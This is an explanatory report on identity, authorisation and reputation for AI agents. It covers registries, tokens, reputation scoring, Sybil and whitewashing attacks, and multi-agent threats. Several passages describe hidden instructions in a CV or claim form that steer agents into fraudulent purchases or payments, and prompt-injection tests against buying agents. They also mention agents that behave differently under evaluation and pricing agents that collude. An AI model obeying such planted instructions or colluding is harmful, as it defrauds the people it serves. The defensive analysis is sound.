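Next, IMDA recommends that the organisation tie each agent's identity to the human user, department or supervising agent that answers for it, and record the capacity in which the agent acts. For example, the recruitment agent acts for a recruiter when it books a ticket at their request, but acts independently when it clears out expired bookings overnight.

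The organisation then enters the agent in a registry. The six agencies advise refusing access to any agent or key that isn't in the registry, and regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are running. This comparison can reveal running agents that have no entry and may be unauthorised, as well as identities left over from agents that no longer run, which an attacker could take over. IMDA also recommends issuing all identities from one central system to prevent "agent sprawl", in which an organisation loses track of the agents it has created. Agents that employees install on their own laptops are harder to track, particularly if they run under the employee's account.

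When the recruitment agent contacts the rail company's agent, each has to authenticate the other. Both present their certificates and prove that they hold the matching private keys by signing data unique to that connection, so an attacker can't reuse a signature recorded earlier. The six agencies recommend using a standard method, mutual transport layer security, for every call between agents or from an agent to a service. They say it also ensures non-repudiation, meaning that a party can't later deny what it did, but that is optimistic because the method authenticates the connection without leaving a signed record of each message. Signing commands, which the agencies recommend separately, would provide better evidence in a dispute.

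The agent also needs permission for the purchase. It can show this with an access token, a digital permit that might allow it to buy up to €600 of tickets before midnight. OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for issuing such tokens, and the Model Context Protocol relies on it. IMDA recommends permissions that are narrow, expire with the task or session, and cannot pass to another agent. They should not exceed the permissions of the person who granted them. Terminal 3's payroll agent carries its limits in a signed credential valid for one payroll cycle.

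Tokens can also be stolen, and a "bearer" token works for anyone who holds it. Fisher recommends tying the token to the agent's private key, so that a thief would need both. He also describes work on tokens that carry less authority each time one agent delegates to another. The recruitment agent could then start a sub-agent to compare fares without letting it buy tickets.

The last step is revocation. If the hotel group retires the agent or suspects someone has stolen its key, it has to remove the registry entry, cancel the certificates and tokens of the agent and any sub-agents, and make sure other organisations stop accepting them. Short lifetimes help when those organisations learn of the revocation late. A thief can use a ten-minute token for at most ten minutes, even if the rail company never hears about the theft, but a key that lasts a year could remain useful for months.

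An agent can pass all these checks and still do harm. If hidden instructions in a CV caused the recruitment agent to buy a ticket for a stranger, the rail company would see a genuine agent with a valid token. The checks would help the company trace the purchase to the hotel group, but they wouldn't prevent it.

Existing identity systems also fit some agents poorly. According to IMDA, they are usually designed for one individual with fixed permissions, while an agent may serve several people with different permissions, or create sub-agents that create their own. Suppose a recruiter and a payroll manager share an agent that can read both applications and salaries. If the recruiter asks what similar employees earn, the agent can look up their salaries, even though the recruiter isn't allowed to see them. The system therefore has to check each time whose request the agent is carrying out.

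### What NIST has settled so far

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example systems from commercially available technology. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed in February that the centre should do so for agents. Their concept paper consists largely of questions to industry, several of them quite basic:

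- Should an agent's identity be permanent, or change with the task?
- Should it be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries?
- How can an organisation grant the least privilege necessary when it can't predict what the agent will need to do?
- How can an agent prove its authority for a specific action?
- How should organisations issue, update and revoke agents' keys?

Booth and colleagues intend to build on existing standards where possible. Besides OAuth, they are considering SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to running software, and SCIM, which creates, updates and removes identities across several systems. Neither was designed for agents, but the concept paper treats much of agent identity as an extension of problems organisations already have with other software.

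The project starts with agents inside an organisation, such as those that manage calendars, analyse security data or deploy code. Booth and colleagues chose this setting because organisations have more control over their own agents and the systems these agents use. The initial work excludes external agents from untrusted sources, though later phases may include public-facing agents. The rail company would therefore find advice on managing its own booking agent, but little on whether to accept the hotel group's agent.

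Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the notice for a conference session on 10 November, that the concept paper attracted more than 600 formal responses. Kotz of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports that two industry coalitions asked that identity links, delegation terms and transaction context be auditable. In September, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens, which apply to agents as well as people.

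NIST was still planning the demonstration project in November. The NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the work as "soliciting comments" and offers a summary of the responses so far. Organisations can already follow NIST's advice on tokens and credentials, but they don't yet have the practice guide the concept paper proposed.

### Why nobody vouches for strangers' agents

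According to Reid and colleagues, trust depends on provenance under single governance. Under shared governance it depends on a mediator, such as a marketplace operator, and in an open environment it depends on verification.

Verification works best for facts that software can check immediately. The rail company can check a signature or demand payment in advance. It is much harder to verify that a stranger's agent will deliver a good translation next week or keep a customer's data private. Payment in advance moves the risk to the buyer, who then has to trust the seller.

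Certificate authorities, organisations whose certificates web browsers accept, solve part of this problem for websites. A certificate usually shows only that its holder controls a domain name, not that the holder is honest, but it lets customers know that they have reached their bank's real website. Agents have no equally accepted issuer, and Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the infrastructure gaps that still need work.

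Nobody has the authority to decide whose credentials for AI agents count. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) quotes the US intelligence official Doug Cossa as saying that federal agencies did not yet have a unified way to establish agents' identities. A credential issuer for the open internet would need acceptance from companies and governments that have much less in common than US agencies do.

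It is also unclear what the issuer should certify. A website's certificate remains accurate after a redesign because the domain name stays the same, but a credential that describes an agent's model and tools may be out of date after the next update. One that describes only the owner remains accurate for longer but gives less information about how the agent will behave. An issuer that vouched for behaviour might also face claims whenever an approved agent cheated somebody, which probably makes the business less attractive.

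Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, add that a central registrar suits entities with a lasting, single point of contact. But people can copy and retire agents within seconds, on platforms that don't trust each other. The paper proposes using decentralised identifiers instead, which anyone can create from a cryptographic key without permission. An agent proves that an identifier is its own by signing with the matching private key.

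This removes the need for a central registrar but not for a trusted issuer. Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can register valid identifiers at negligible cost. To learn anything more, the rail company would need a signed claim about the agent, for example that it acts for the hotel group, and a reason to believe the signer. Existing institutions might sign such claims for particular purposes. A bank, for instance, already knows its customers and could confirm that an agent may spend from an account, but it would know much less about whether the agent gives sound medical information.

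Consumers' agents are even harder to identify, because businesses have little or no control over how people set them up. Fisher notes that if customers share their passwords with their agents, a business may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, is in the early stages of developing ways to tie an agent's credentials to its user. Fisher expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy to use.

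### How reputation services are meant to work

When nobody can vouch for an agent, its past conduct might still help others judge it. Hu and colleagues describe reputation as a loop. After an agent completes a job, the people or agents it dealt with report what happened, and a service combines the reports into a record under the agent's name. Others consult the record before they delegate work, so an agent with a better record gets more work, which leads to new reports.

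The loop gives strangers information about how an agent is likely to behave, and it gives the party behind the agent a reason to behave well. On eBay, for example, sellers with strong records can charge measurably higher prices, and would lose that advantage if they cheated.

A reputation can be useful even if only some people know it. Hu and colleagues cite a result from evolutionary game theory about people who help strangers because others may later reward them for it. Cooperation can last if *q* > *c*/*b*, where *q* is the probability of knowing the other party's reputation, *c* is the cost of helping and *b* is the benefit to the recipient. If help costs $2 and is worth $10 to the recipient, cooperation can last when people know each other's reputations more than 20% of the time.

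Two projects show what such a service for agents might look like. Project NANDA, which began at MIT, focuses mainly on finding agents and checking claims about them. Its index links each agent's name to a signed description of the agent, including its capabilities and where to reach it. The index doesn't produce a reputation by itself, but a reputation service needs a name to attach reports to.

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for Ethereum, a public blockchain (a shared database that no single organisation controls). Its identity registry lists agents, its reputation registry holds feedback from those who have dealt with them, and its validation registry holds the results of independent checks on their work. Other services can read the feedback and calculate their own scores, so two buyers may draw different conclusions from it.

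There are many ways to calculate a score. The Beta Reputation System, a method from 2002, estimates the probability that the next job will go well:

score = (good reports + 1) / (good reports + bad reports + 2)

An agent with no reports scores 0.5. After 98 good reports and no bad ones, it scores 0.99. The method assumes that an agent's probability of behaving well never changes.

A single score can also hide differences between tasks. An agent might have an excellent record in translation and none in handling money. In *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) therefore keep a separate reputation for each topic. They also link the agent's code and blockchain identity to the responsible user, so that bad reports can be traced to that user. They ran simulations and built a prototype to measure the resources verification uses, but have not tested a complete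 system in use.

### The case against reputations for agents

Hu and colleagues argue that these services copy a human institution without the conditions that make it work. A person has one body, remembers past punishments and can't easily become somebody else. But an agent's owner can replace its model, instructions, tools or memory while the agent keeps its name and reputation.

They identify eight conditions for a working reputation system, and argue that agents undermine all of them.

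| Condition | Problem with agents |
|---|---|
| The same party persists over time | The name can stay while the parts change |
| Past behaviour predicts future behaviour | Updates and new instructions change behaviour |
| The same parties meet repeatedly | An owner can replace the agent between meetings |
| Parties remember what happened | Owners or attackers can erase or alter an agent's memory |
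| Others can observe behaviour | An agent may behave differently when under evaluation |
| Punishment hurts | The agent itself has nothing to lose |
| A new identity is expensive | A copy or new account costs almost nothing |
| Others learn from the punishment | Other agents don't see it or change because of it |

Hu and colleagues call agents "dissociative", by analogy with dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has several distinct identities. Courts have long disagreed about how to assign responsibility in such cases. The comparison only illustrates the problem, and the argument itself rests on how developers build and change agents.

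The most serious criticism is that an agent can keep its name while its configuration (the parts that determine its behaviour) changes. According to Hu and colleagues, NANDA attaches trust to credentials and named addresses, and ERC-8004 ties identity to a blockchain wallet. Neither would necessarily reveal that an owner had replaced the agent's model.

Suppose the agent with 98 good reports receives a cheaper model that fails half the time. After another 20 jobs, 10 of them bad, its Beta score is 109/120, or about 0.91. A new customer would expect it to fail about once in 11 jobs, not once in two. The owner may not have intended to deceive anyone, because model suppliers often update their products without telling users.

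An agent's behaviour can also change without a new model. Hu and colleagues cite research in which emotional or philosophical conversations made models drift from their usual persona about seven times faster. Another team tried to plant false memories in agents using only ordinary queries and succeeded 98.2% of the time. These results show that agents can be unstable, but not how often agents in commercial use change enough to make their ratings misleading.

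The other main difficulty is punishing agents. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, normally stay fixed while people use it, so a bad review doesn't change the model. Developers can record the punishment in the agent's memory, and the agent may then produce an apology, but the effect disappears if they clear the memory.

Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation systems for agents could do harm. Users may delegate riskier tasks to an agent with a high score, and the score may distract regulators from the owner, who could prevent the harm. Reputation systems also create new opportunities for fraud, such as discarding a bad record and starting again.

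### How far the argument holds

The argument is strongest against a system that tries to discipline the agent itself. But a bad reputation, like other sanctions, can put pressure on the principal. If rail companies stop selling to the hotel group because its agent keeps cancelling bookings, the group's managers have a good reason to fix the agent.

Hu and colleagues accept that this works today for services with an identifiable operator. They expect it to fail as chains of delegation grow longer, because the person at the top may understand and control little of what happens below. It fails completely if an agent has no principal, for instance because its owner has abandoned it. A marketplace can avoid this last problem by refusing agents without a known principal, much as the six agencies recommend refusing unregistered ones. In an open environment, each participant would have to enforce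 that rule alone.

Companies are hard to reconcile with the claim that reputation needs a body, because they replace their staff, software and suppliers, yet customers still find their reputations useful. Hu and colleagues reply that corporate reputation ultimately depends on people, such as shareholders and executives, who lose money or face prosecution. That is true, but it applies equally to an agent whose owner loses money when the agent's reputation falls. Reputation seems to depend on somebody having something to lose if the company or agent behaves badly, and a deposit can help ensure this even for a newcomer.

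The problem of changing parts is harder to dismiss, because it can make a reputation inaccurate even when the principal is honest. One solution is to attach reports to a particular configuration. If the agent with the cheaper model had started a new record, its score after 20 jobs would have been 11/22, or 0.5, which is correct in this example. Hu and colleagues support a form of this solution called configuration binding, in which any change to the model, instructions, tools or memory triggers a new evaluation and resets the reputation.

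Resetting an agent's reputation after every change would make reputation nearly useless. Many agents add to their memory after every job, so they would never collect a second report. Even with weekly resets, an agent that completes 20 jobs a week would never reach 100 reports, if that is how many customers want to see. But if the system ignores small changes, an owner could alter an agent's behaviour with one sentence in its instructions without losing its reputation. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not solved the problem of how large a change should trigger a reset. A reasonable compromise might be to keep the principal's long-term record separate from the record of the agent's current version, and show customers both.

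The system also has to detect changes that an owner doesn't report. The six agencies recommend attestation, in which an agent proves cryptographically that it runs the expected code. Attestation is less informative if the agent sends its requests to a model on another company's servers, because that model can change while the agent's code stays the same.

Ramil and colleagues propose comparing an agent's behaviour with a fingerprint of the registered version's behaviour. They prove that this check detects tampering under certain assumptions. In practice, a harmless update could also change the fingerprint, and a dishonest owner could make the agent imitate the old behaviour until it received a valuable job.

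The six agencies themselves recommend reputation and trust scores, and advise lowering an agent's score when it behaves unusually. They give no formula and don't say who should collect the reports. The argument about punishment is a weak objection to this kind of score. An organisation that runs its own agents knows when their parts change. It can also protect itself by automatically cutting an agent's access when its score is low, even though the agent can't be punished.

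Hu and colleagues would largely replace reputation with controls that act before or during a transaction. Besides configuration binding, they propose monitoring agents continuously and automatically restricting or stopping any that deviate from their declared behaviour. An insurer can do this with its own agents, and a marketplace can require it of its members. On the open internet, where buyers most need information about strangers, nobody has the necessary access unless the agent's owner grants it. Cryptographic proofs could let an owner show that a configuration is unchanged without revealing it, but owners have little reason to provide such proofs until enough customers refuse agents without them.

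## Attacks that falsify an agent's reputation

Falsifying an unreliable agent's reputation is often cheaper for its owner than making the agent more reliable. The five main ways to do this each exploit a different assumption behind reputation systems. The examples here use the Beta score, (positive + 1) / (positive + negative + 2), so a translation agent with 2 positive reports and 8 negative ones scores 3/12, or 0.25.

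| Attack | Assumption it breaks | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-endorsement through many identities (Sybil attack) | Each report comes from a different party | 78 false endorsements raise it from 0.25 to 0.90 |
| Identity reset | A bad record follows whoever earned it | One new account raises it from 0.25 to 0.50 |
| False complaints | Complaints describe real dealings | Eight complaints lower a new rival's score from 0.90 to 0.50 |
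| Tampered records | The stored record matches what reviewers reported | Any score the attacker chooses |
| Persuasive descriptions | Buyers judge an agent by its record | None, because the buyer relies on the seller's own claims |

Researchers also call identity reset "whitewashing" and false complaints "bad-mouthing", as in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026).

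### Endorsing an agent through many identities

If the translation agent's owner registers 78 other agents and each files a good report, the score rises to 81/90, or 0.90, although the translations are no better.

John Douceur showed in 2002 that Sybil attacks are always possible unless a central authority certifies identities, a result that Hu and colleagues cite. This is because a network participant sees only a stranger's messages, and one computer can send messages under many names.

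Hu and colleagues also cite a 2005 proof by Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman that no useful reputation system can be both symmetric and Sybil-proof. A symmetric system uses only the record of who reported on whom and gives no identity special status, so an attacker could copy the whole network of honest users with fake ones, and the system would have no basis for preferring the originals.

If the service knew that all 78 endorsers had the same principal, it could count their reports as one. The agent would then have 3 good reports and 8 bad ones, and a score of 4/13, or about 0.31.

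Without that knowledge, the main obstacle is the cost of an identity. Suppose a score of 0.90 would let the owner earn $200 from jobs the agent then botches. At $5 per identity, 78 endorsers cost $390 and the fraud loses money, but at one cent each they cost only 78 cents. The fraud breaks even at $200/78, or about $2.56 per identity. If it would earn $20,000, each identity would have to cost more than $256 to deter it, and few honest users would pay that to open an account.

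### How cheap endorsements are in practice

ERC-8004, the proposed Ethereum standard for agent registries, has had working registries since January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li et al., 2026) covers every registration and report on three blockchains up to 13 May, with more than 170,000 agents and 150,000 reports.

The software blocks ratings from accounts linked to the agent, but the agent's owner can rate it from another account. Reviewers don't have to show that they ever dealt with the agent. The median fee for filing a report was $0.055 on the Ethereum blockchain and $0.0027 on the Base blockchain. At the Base fee, the 78 endorsements in the example would cost about 21 cents.

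Xiong and colleagues calculated that the median agent on each blockchain needed just one top rating to lift its average above 90 out of 100. The median agent on Base had received only about $0.70 in payments, but that was still 259 times the cost of the attack.

They also looked for signs of actual manipulation by tracing which account first sent money to each reviewer. This method flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as probable Sybils. Without the flagged reviewers' reports, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base would have none.

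A common source of money suggests coordination but doesn't prove deception, since a company that opens accounts for its customers could fund them all from one source. The largest groups did behave suspiciously, giving many agents the same scores and labels. However, the flagged reports did not always inflate scores. Among agents that also had other reports, removing the flagged ones lowered scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but raised them by a median of 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain.

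The standard's specification warns that a simple average is open to Sybil attacks, and it leaves users to choose whose reports to count. But Xiong and colleagues found that the services meant to help users tell which reviewers are honest did not yet exist.

### What Moltbook shows

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that drew wide attention in early 2026. The cloud security company Wiz reports in *Hacking Moltbook* that the site's database was open to anyone. The database listed about 1.5 million registered agents but 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents per owner. Moltbook didn't limit how fast anyone could register agents or check whether an "agent" was really a person with a script.

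Reid and colleagues cite the figures as some evidence of identity fabrication. The figures show how easy a Sybil attack would have been but don't prove that one took place. People may have legitimate reasons to run several agents, and an owner with 88 agents deceives others only if they believe the agents are independent. Wiz suggests that the ratio "likely reflects how early" this kind of platform still is.

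Many of the accounts also seem to have done very little. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counted only 38,830 accounts that had written posts and 18,285 that had written comments by 8 February, after removing posts repeated more than 1,000 times. A pattern of votes between accounts that share an owner but appear unconnected would be better evidence of fraud.

### Tying agents to people

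The most direct defence against Sybil attacks is to tie every agent to a verified principal, so that a reputation service can recognise endorsements that come from the same source. Ramil and colleagues, for example, propose that each agent carry a cryptographic, time-limited delegation from an accountable human.

This only works if an attacker can't create principals as easily as agents. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend proof of personhood, which gives each human at most one root credential. They compare it to existing checks based on state documents, phone numbers or credit cards, which are hard to scale. An attacker can still pay real people to lend their names, much as dishonest sellers pay for fake product reviews. At $10 each, the 78 endorsements would cost $780, which would make the $200 fraud unprofitable but not a $20,000 one.

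Proof of personhood doesn't suit companies well, because one person can own several. Counting each principal once also discards useful information. A publisher that has bought 78 good translations knows much more about the agent than someone who has bought one, but their reports would have the same weight.

Publicly linking agents to their principals would considerably reduce privacy. Anyone could see that the agent asking about a medical condition and the agent applying for jobs belong to the same person, and buyers might hesitate to criticise a powerful seller under a traceable name. A marketplace could keep the links to itself and publish only the corrected scores, but its database of links would be valuable and could leak. Moltbook's exposed database included about 35,000 email addresses.

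### Detecting linked accounts

A service can also look for signs that accounts are linked, as Xiong and colleagues did by tracing payments. Reid and colleagues point out that online marketplaces already use account data and behaviour to find fake reviews. This doesn't require anyone to submit a passport, but it does mean monitoring everyone's activity.

Detection is less reliable than verified identity because attackers can change their behaviour once they learn what the service looks for. Some familiar signals, such as similar wording, may also be weaker for agents than for people, because the agents of unrelated users may write very similar reviews if they run on the same model. Mistakes can seriously harm honest users, particularly a new agent that loses its only two reports because both reviewers used the same payment provider.

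### Making endorsements cost real money

*Anduin* (2026), by Ramji, Zeng and colleagues at the payments company Circle, proposes a system that needs no identity checks or written reviews. It calculates ratings from payments that agents have already made on public blockchains.

The system starts from the services a buyer already pays. It finds other buyers that pay those same services and looks at what else they buy. Suppose a buyer has spent $4 at a data service. A second buyer has spent $8 there and $8 at an unfamiliar translation service, and a third has spent $1 at each. In one version of the system, each of the other buyers contributes the smallest of three amounts:

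- what the first buyer spent at the data service
- what the other buyer spent at the data service
- what the other buyer spent at the translation service.

The second buyer contributes $4 and the third $1, so the translation service's rating is 5.

An attacker can create thousands of fake buyers and have them pay its own service at almost no cost, because the money comes back. But those payments raise the service's rating for a real buyer only if the fake buyers also pay services that buyer already uses, and the attacker doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that the attacker's rating can never exceed the amount it spends at those services, however many identities it creates. Cheng and Friedman's result doesn't rule this out because it applies only to symmetric systems, and this system gives each buyer ratings based on its own past payments.

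*AgentValve* (2026) uses a related idea to authorise payments. In its network, an attacker can't use extra identities to increase the trust that honest agents extend to the attacker's group.

Ramji and colleagues tested Anduin on 66 million payments totaling $6.1 million, and simulated attacks on 813 buyers that had gone on to try a new service.

| | Counting shared customers | Anduin's best version |
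|---|---|---|
| Ranked the buyer's actual next choice first | 23.2% | 22.8% |
| Cost of first place for all 813 buyers | $358 | $8,259 |
| Cost of a top-25 place for all 813 buyers | $50 | $554 |

Anduin predicted buyers' choices about as well as the standard method and cost 23 times as much to manipulate. The attack cost $8,259, or 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in total. Targeting only the largest buyer was much cheaper, since reaching first place with that buyer cost $291, or 2.3% of the buyer's spending.

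An attack may cost less than these figures suggest, because the attacker may have a use for the services it buys. The proof also assumes that the attacker owns none of the services the buyer already pays. Finally, a payment doesn't show whether the buyer liked the service.

Newcomers are at a disadvantage here too. A service has no rating until it shares at least one customer with the buyer's existing services, and a buyer with no payment history sees no ratings.

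### Starting again under a new name

An owner whose agent has a bad record can abandon the agent's name and register it under a new account. This raises the translation agent's score from 0.25 to 0.50.

An identity reset also makes a Sybil attack much cheaper. The old identity needed 78 false endorsements to reach 0.90 because it had eight complaints to outweigh. A fresh identity needs only eight endorsements, which give it a score of 9/10. At $5 per identity, the owner pays $45 for nine accounts (the fresh identity and its eight endorsers) instead of $390 for 78, so the $200 fraud becomes profitable.

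Binding reviewers to principals only partly solves this. If the owner's eight endorsements count as one, the new identity still scores 2/3. The service must also bind the rated agent to its principal and carry over earlier complaints against that principal.

If it can't do that, it can make new names less attractive by giving them a low score. Hu and colleagues cite a 2001 result by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick that when new identities are free, no stable arrangement does better than making newcomers "pay their dues" before others trust them. For example, a service could change the formula to (positive + 1) / (positive + negative + 10). A new agent would then start at 0.10, while the translation agent's old identity would score 0.15, so its owner would gain nothing by resetting.

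This protection also makes it harder for honest newcomers to build a reputation. A new agent needs 80 good reports to reach 0.90 under the stricter formula, compared with eight under the original. This gives established agents an advantage unrelated to quality. The stricter formula also does little against Sybil attacks when endorsements are cheap, as they are on Base, where 80 cost 22 cents.

Deposits discourage both attacks without permanently lowering newcomers' scores. If every identity required a refundable $500 deposit, the owner would have to tie up $39,000 for 78 endorsers. But a refundable deposit costs much less than a fee of the same size. At 5% annual interest, locking up $39,000 for a month costs about $160, less than the $200 the fraud earns. The deposits therefore deter the owner only if the owner has a realistic chance of losing them.

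Deposits suit markets with large payments much better than those with small ones. A business that handles large contracts can probably afford a $500 deposit. But the median payment in the data Ramji and colleagues used was one cent, and a seller would need 50,000 sales at that price to take in $500.

### False complaints against rivals

False complaints do the most damage to agents with short records. A new competitor with eight good reports has a score of 0.90, and eight false complaints reduce it to 0.50. A competitor with 98 good reports would fall that far only after 98 false complaints.

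ERC-8004 allows reviewers to submit almost any number as a rating, so one extreme report can outweigh all the others when ratings are averaged. Xiong and colleagues calculated that one such report could reduce the most-reviewed agent's average from 99.9 to zero, even though the agent had 1,552 reports. Limiting ratings to a fixed range would prevent this, though many false ratings within that range could still move the average. Using the median would help more, because an attacker would need to control about half of the reports to choose the result.

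The victim has few remedies. Under ERC-8004, anyone can reply to a report, but only its reviewer can withdraw the report. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) recorded 980 reports and no withdrawals.

A service could accept complaints only from reviewers who can prove they paid for a job. This would be a large change for ERC-8004, where over 98% of reports on each blockchain cited neither a payment nor a specific task. A rival could still buy a cheap job and lie about it, but each false complaint would cost the rival at least the price of the job. The service could also give more weight to complaints about expensive jobs.

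*Breaking the Secret* (2026) combines a deposit penalty with verification of reports, so that agents can't profit by accusing others falsely. This is practical when software can check the accusation, such as a claim that one robot blocked another's path. A claim that a translation read badly is much harder to verify.

Such deposits can also discourage honest complaints. Suppose a complaint requires a $20 deposit and the verification process wrongly rejects one true complaint in ten. An honest buyer would then lose an average of $2 per complaint. A buyer who lost $1 on a bad translation has little reason to take that risk, so small-scale cheating could go unreported.

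### Tampered and stolen records

Wiz could change existing posts on Moltbook without logging in. The company points out that this raises doubts about the posts, votes and karma scores (the site's measure of reputation) from that period. Wiz doesn't report that anyone altered votes, and Moltbook fixed the flaw about three hours after Wiz first contacted it.

The database also exposed the secret tokens that agents used to prove their identity. An outsider with a token could take over an agent, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* notes that they could then edit or delete its posts. An attacker who takes over a respected agent gains its good reputation without falsifying any reports.

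Attackers may also be able to buy a good reputation. An ERC-8004 identity is a transferable token, and reports attach to the identity, so an owner can sell an agent's name and history together. A reputation service could at least show when an agent last changed hands. Erasing the record at every sale would be safer for the agent's customers, but it would penalise anyone who sold an honest business.

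Storing reports on a blockchain makes them hard to alter, whether they are true or false. A record may already be wrong when it is stored. Halborn, a blockchain security company, warns that attackers could use prompt injection to make an agent's task log describe harmful actions as good work, though it gives no examples of this happening.

To make falsification harder, reviewers can sign their reports so that any later change invalidates the signature, and services can keep task logs where the rated agent can't write to them. Signatures don't reveal that somebody has deleted a report, so other parties need to hold copies. If those copies are public, competitors can see who bought what from whom.

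### Descriptions that persuade a buying agent

A seller can also try to influence the buyer's agent directly, without tampering with the reputation system. The agent may give an invented review in the seller's advertising the same weight as a real one.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), from Microsoft, tested this in simulated markets for restaurants and building contractors. Buying agents searched for businesses, messaged the businesses' agents and made payments. The paper compared honest business descriptions with five kinds of manipulation: fake awards, invented reviews, alarming claims about competitors, and a mild and a strong form of prompt injection. It ran each experiment five times.

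Vulnerability varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted manipulation. Manipulative businesses typically received fewer than one of three possible payments from them, although strong prompt injection raised this to 1.6 for Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable, and prompt injection often redirected all of their payments to the manipulative business. Fake awards and invented reviews also worked on the two open models.

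All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about the best current ones. The differences between models are more likely to remain relevant, because many people will run their agents on cheap models.

In the experiments, every model also strongly preferred the first offer it received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time. No rating can fix this, because a seller with a poor reputation could still win business by replying quickly, unless the buyer's software made the agent wait and compare offers.

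The same kind of manipulation is possible with tools, which agents often choose by reading their descriptions in a public directory. Reid and colleagues cite research in which poisoned tool descriptions on live servers were highly effective against agents. They recommend treating whatever a remote tool returns as untrusted and removing or isolating any text that looks like an instruction. They also suggest that publishers sign their tools.

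A filter that removes instructions won't catch an invented review, because the review isn't an instruction. A signature doesn't help either, since it shows who published a description but not whether it is true. The buyer's software would be safer if it took ratings only from the reputation service and labeled everything the seller wrote as unverified. The drawback is that a new seller has no ratings and may have only its description to offer.

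### The bias towards praise

Reputations can also become too favourable without any attack. Human ratings already tend to be generous. Hu and colleagues note that nearly all Airbnb listings have between 4.5 and 5 stars. Agents may make the problem worse when they pass on their opinions of each other.

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built a reputation system for 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. The agents formed opinions of those they met, gossiped about them and decided whom to deal with again. In one scenario, each agent chose whether to join an energy-saving programme that benefited everyone but was inconvenient. The share that joined was 85% with the reputation system and 19% without it.

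About 90% of the gossip in that scenario was positive, according to an automated classifier, and agents that others discussed more often had better reputations. Ren and colleagues contrast this with human gossip. But since 85% of the agents were cooperating, much of the praise may have been deserved. The study doesn't show how much criticism the agents held back. To measure a bias toward praise, researchers could give agents a fixed mix of good and bad experiences and count how many of each they pass on.

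If agents do suppress criticism, fraud requires fewer false endorsements. Suppose only four of the translation agent's eight dissatisfied customers report their experience. Its score is then 3/8, or about 0.38, before its owner does anything dishonest, and the owner needs only 42 false endorsements, instead of 78, to reach 0.90.

Reid and colleagues argue that a reputation system for agents must resist Sybil attacks and correct the bias towards praise, for instance by rewarding negative reports. They found that, as of August 2026, no deployed system did either. They also think that doing both would require an agreement across platforms, which no single operator has the standing to bring about.

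The two goals can conflict. Rewards for negative reports would attract false complaints, especially from owners with many identities, so a service would probably need to solve the Sybil problem first. Anduin, which Ramji and colleagues published three months later, makes Sybil attacks much more expensive in simulations. But it can't correct the bias towards praise, because it relies entirely on payments and can't record complaints.

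## Attacks that work through several agents

An attacker who controls one agent can often affect others beyond their direct reach, because agents act on each other's messages, use the same tools and make decisions together. Each agent may pass every identity check and stay within its permissions while the group does something harmful. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt (2025) argues that securing agents one at a time cannot deal with such threats, because the threats come from interactions between agents.

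| Mechanism | What enters | How it spreads | Result | Where to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited trust | A compromised agent | Requests to agents with more powers | Actions the attacker couldn't take directly | At the receiving agent, before it acts |
| Spreading instructions | Hostile text in a message, web page or tool | Agents repeat the text or read the same source | Many compromised agents | Where agents take in text, and at the shared source |
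| Swayed group decision | One or more dishonest participants | Arguments and votes | A wrong decision that appears to have support | In the voting rules and the choice of participants |
| Collusion | A shared strategy | Messages, or observation of each other's behaviour | Harm to outsiders, such as higher prices | At the marketplace, which can observe all participants |

All four kinds of damage can also occur without an attacker. An agent can pass on an honest mistake, and pricing agents can settle on high prices without instructions to do so. Defences against attackers have to account for attempts to get around them, which isn't a concern with honest mistakes. When coordination was unplanned, investigators may find no culprit.

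### Exploiting the trust of other agents

Suppose an insurer has an intake agent, which reads customers' documents but cannot spend money, and a payment agent, which can. A fraudster hides instructions in a claim form that cause the intake agent to tell the payment agent that the claim has been approved and should be paid into the fraudster's account. The payment agent sends the money because the message is genuinely from an agent it recognizes.

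This is the "confused deputy" pattern from the procurement scenario. Reid and colleagues explain that language models are particularly susceptible to it because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind an instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that, besides hiding instructions in a document, attackers can gain initial access by stealing credentials, tampering with components or altering messages between agents.

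Agents also seem to be poor at recognising when another agent is hostile. Reid and colleagues cite a benchmark based on Werewolf, a party game in which some players secretly work against the rest. Agents in the deceiving role won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. This is only weak evidence about how agents would perform in an insurer's claims pipeline, but it suggests that organisations shouldn't rely on agents to detect deception by other agents.

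The payment agent should therefore not treat a message as proof of approval. Before each payment, it could check a claims record that the intake agent cannot edit. This would stop the fraud even if the intake agent's message were convincing. The insurer must also prevent the intake agent from creating a new agent with payment powers and giving it the forbidden task.

Checking an agent's authority again at the moment of action can prevent some accidents as well as attacks. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer's agent negotiates for several days with a spending limit of $20,000. The buyer notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and closes the deal above the new limit. The buyer then has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

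### Instructions that spread between agents

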